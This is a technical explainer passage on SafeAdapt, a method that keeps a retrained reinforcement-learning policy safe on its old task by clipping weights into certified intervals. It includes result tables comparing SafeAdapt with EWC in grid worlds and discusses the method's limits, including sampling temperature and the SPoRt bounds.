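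Retraining then works as usual, except that the program clips every weight back into its interval after each step. If a weight starts at 1.0 with a half-width of 0.1 and a step moves it to 1.15, the program resets it to 1.10. Every network in the box satisfies the hard rule on the old task, so the policy continues to satisfy it on that task throughout retraining, whatever the new rewards are.

A soft penalty gives no such guarantee. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), the main alternative in the experiments, penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the old task. A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty, as it can the finite penalties in chatbot training.

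### Results on small grids

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the new task moves the apples. Only the Frozen Lake agent receives a signal that identifies the task. Without that signal, it is harder to keep the old behaviour while learning the new one.

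Before computing a box, Anisimov and colleagues fine-tuned the original policies until they chose a safe action in every critical state. They then retrained them with PPO, the policy gradient method used for the humanoid robot, in three ways. The table gives averages over ten random seeds:

| Environment | Retraining | Critical states handled safely | Safe trajectories, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
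|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | Unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | Unconstrained | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, a small loss of safety across the critical states made most trajectories unsafe. The unconstrained agent's share of critical states handled safely was 0.88 on every seed, which is consistent with one wrong choice in eight critical states. If the agent's usual route passes through that state, one wrong choice is enough to put it in a hole. The share of critical states handled safely is therefore a poor guide to accident risk unless it is exactly 1.

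Poisoned Apple shows the opposite mismatch. The unconstrained and EWC policies also had unsafe choices in some critical states, but their trajectories never reached them from the starting position used in the test, so SafeAdapt had no visible safety benefit. Its guarantee would matter if the agent started somewhere else.

The certificate does not guarantee that the agent performs its task well. In Poisoned Apple, the original policy earned 1.96 on the old task, and SafeAdapt's retrained policy earned 0.91, no more than the unconstrained one. In Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt's reward of 0.90 means that one policy in ten satisfied the hard rule by avoiding the holes but didn't reach the goal.

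Anisimov and colleagues also compared the methods on larger lakes with a different arrangement of holes, using the same network size throughout:

| Grid | Retraining | Critical states handled safely | Safe trajectories, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | Unconstrained | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
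| 6×6 | Unconstrained | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 8×8 | Unconstrained | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On the largest grid, SafeAdapt did not always learn the new task. The averages of 0.88 and 0.12 match seven and one out of eight runs, but no count out of the reported ten, so probably only one run failed. This is too little evidence to show how quickly the box becomes restrictive as the problem grows.

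The comparison with EWC depends on the strength of EWC's penalty. The listed settings use a single value for both environments, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more safety, perhaps with worse performance on the new task. SafeAdapt's advantage is that its safety figure of 1.00 follows from a proof and doesn't depend on finding the right penalty.

### What the certificate leaves out

The proof requires a finite set of states and a complete list of their unsafe actions. A rule such as "next to a hole, do not step towards it" can generate the list, so the engineer doesn't have to write it by hand. But a run-time filter could use the same list to block unsafe actions without constraining the weights. Anisimov and colleagues reply that a filter can hide that the policy no longer behaves safely on its own.

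The list also covers only the next step. A car moving too fast to stop may reach a state where every action leads to a crash, and the method excludes such states by assumption. Similarly, if the ice were slippery and any step could randomly slide sideways, a cell with holes above and below would have no safe action. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the list from a shield, a run-time filter usually built from a simplified model of the environment, which could extend the method to rules that span several steps. The guarantee also covers only the old task, so an agent can still fall into the new task's holes while it learns.

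Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify average accuracy on a sample, so they don't need a complete list. They trained classifiers to detect hate speech in one collection of comments, then updated them on five others while guaranteeing a minimum accuracy on the original examples. Extending the guarantee to new comments of the same kind requires a statistical margin. With 1,000 examples that weren't used to choose the box, and 95% confidence, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is 3.9 percentage points. The guarantee limits the share of mistakes but doesn't rule out any particular one. Only a single linear layer could change in these tests, which kept the interval bounds from loosening over many layers.

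Finally, the guarantee assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. If it samples actions from the certified probabilities instead, its chance of picking an unsafe one can be just under 1/(m + 1), which is almost one third when each state has two safe actions. Over ten such states, its chance of making no unsafe choice could be as low as 1.7%.

Even that limit applies only at the temperature used for the certificate. Anisimov and colleagues' settings appear to multiply the logits by at least 10 before computing S, which gives the top action a far higher probability than it has at T = 1. Suppose one safe action is 1.12 times as probable as each of three unsafe ones. After multiplying the logits by 10, S is just above 1/2 and the policy passes. At T = 1, the same policy would choose an unsafe action 73% of the time.

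*SPoRt*, a 2025 method, suits agents that choose actions at random, because it bounds the probability of a violation. The new policy can make any action at most α times as likely as it was under the original policy, so a sequence of t actions is at most α^t times as likely. If the original policy violates the rule in 0.1% of episodes and α = 1.1, the bound on the new policy's violation rate is about 12% for 50-step episodes. For 100-step episodes, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.
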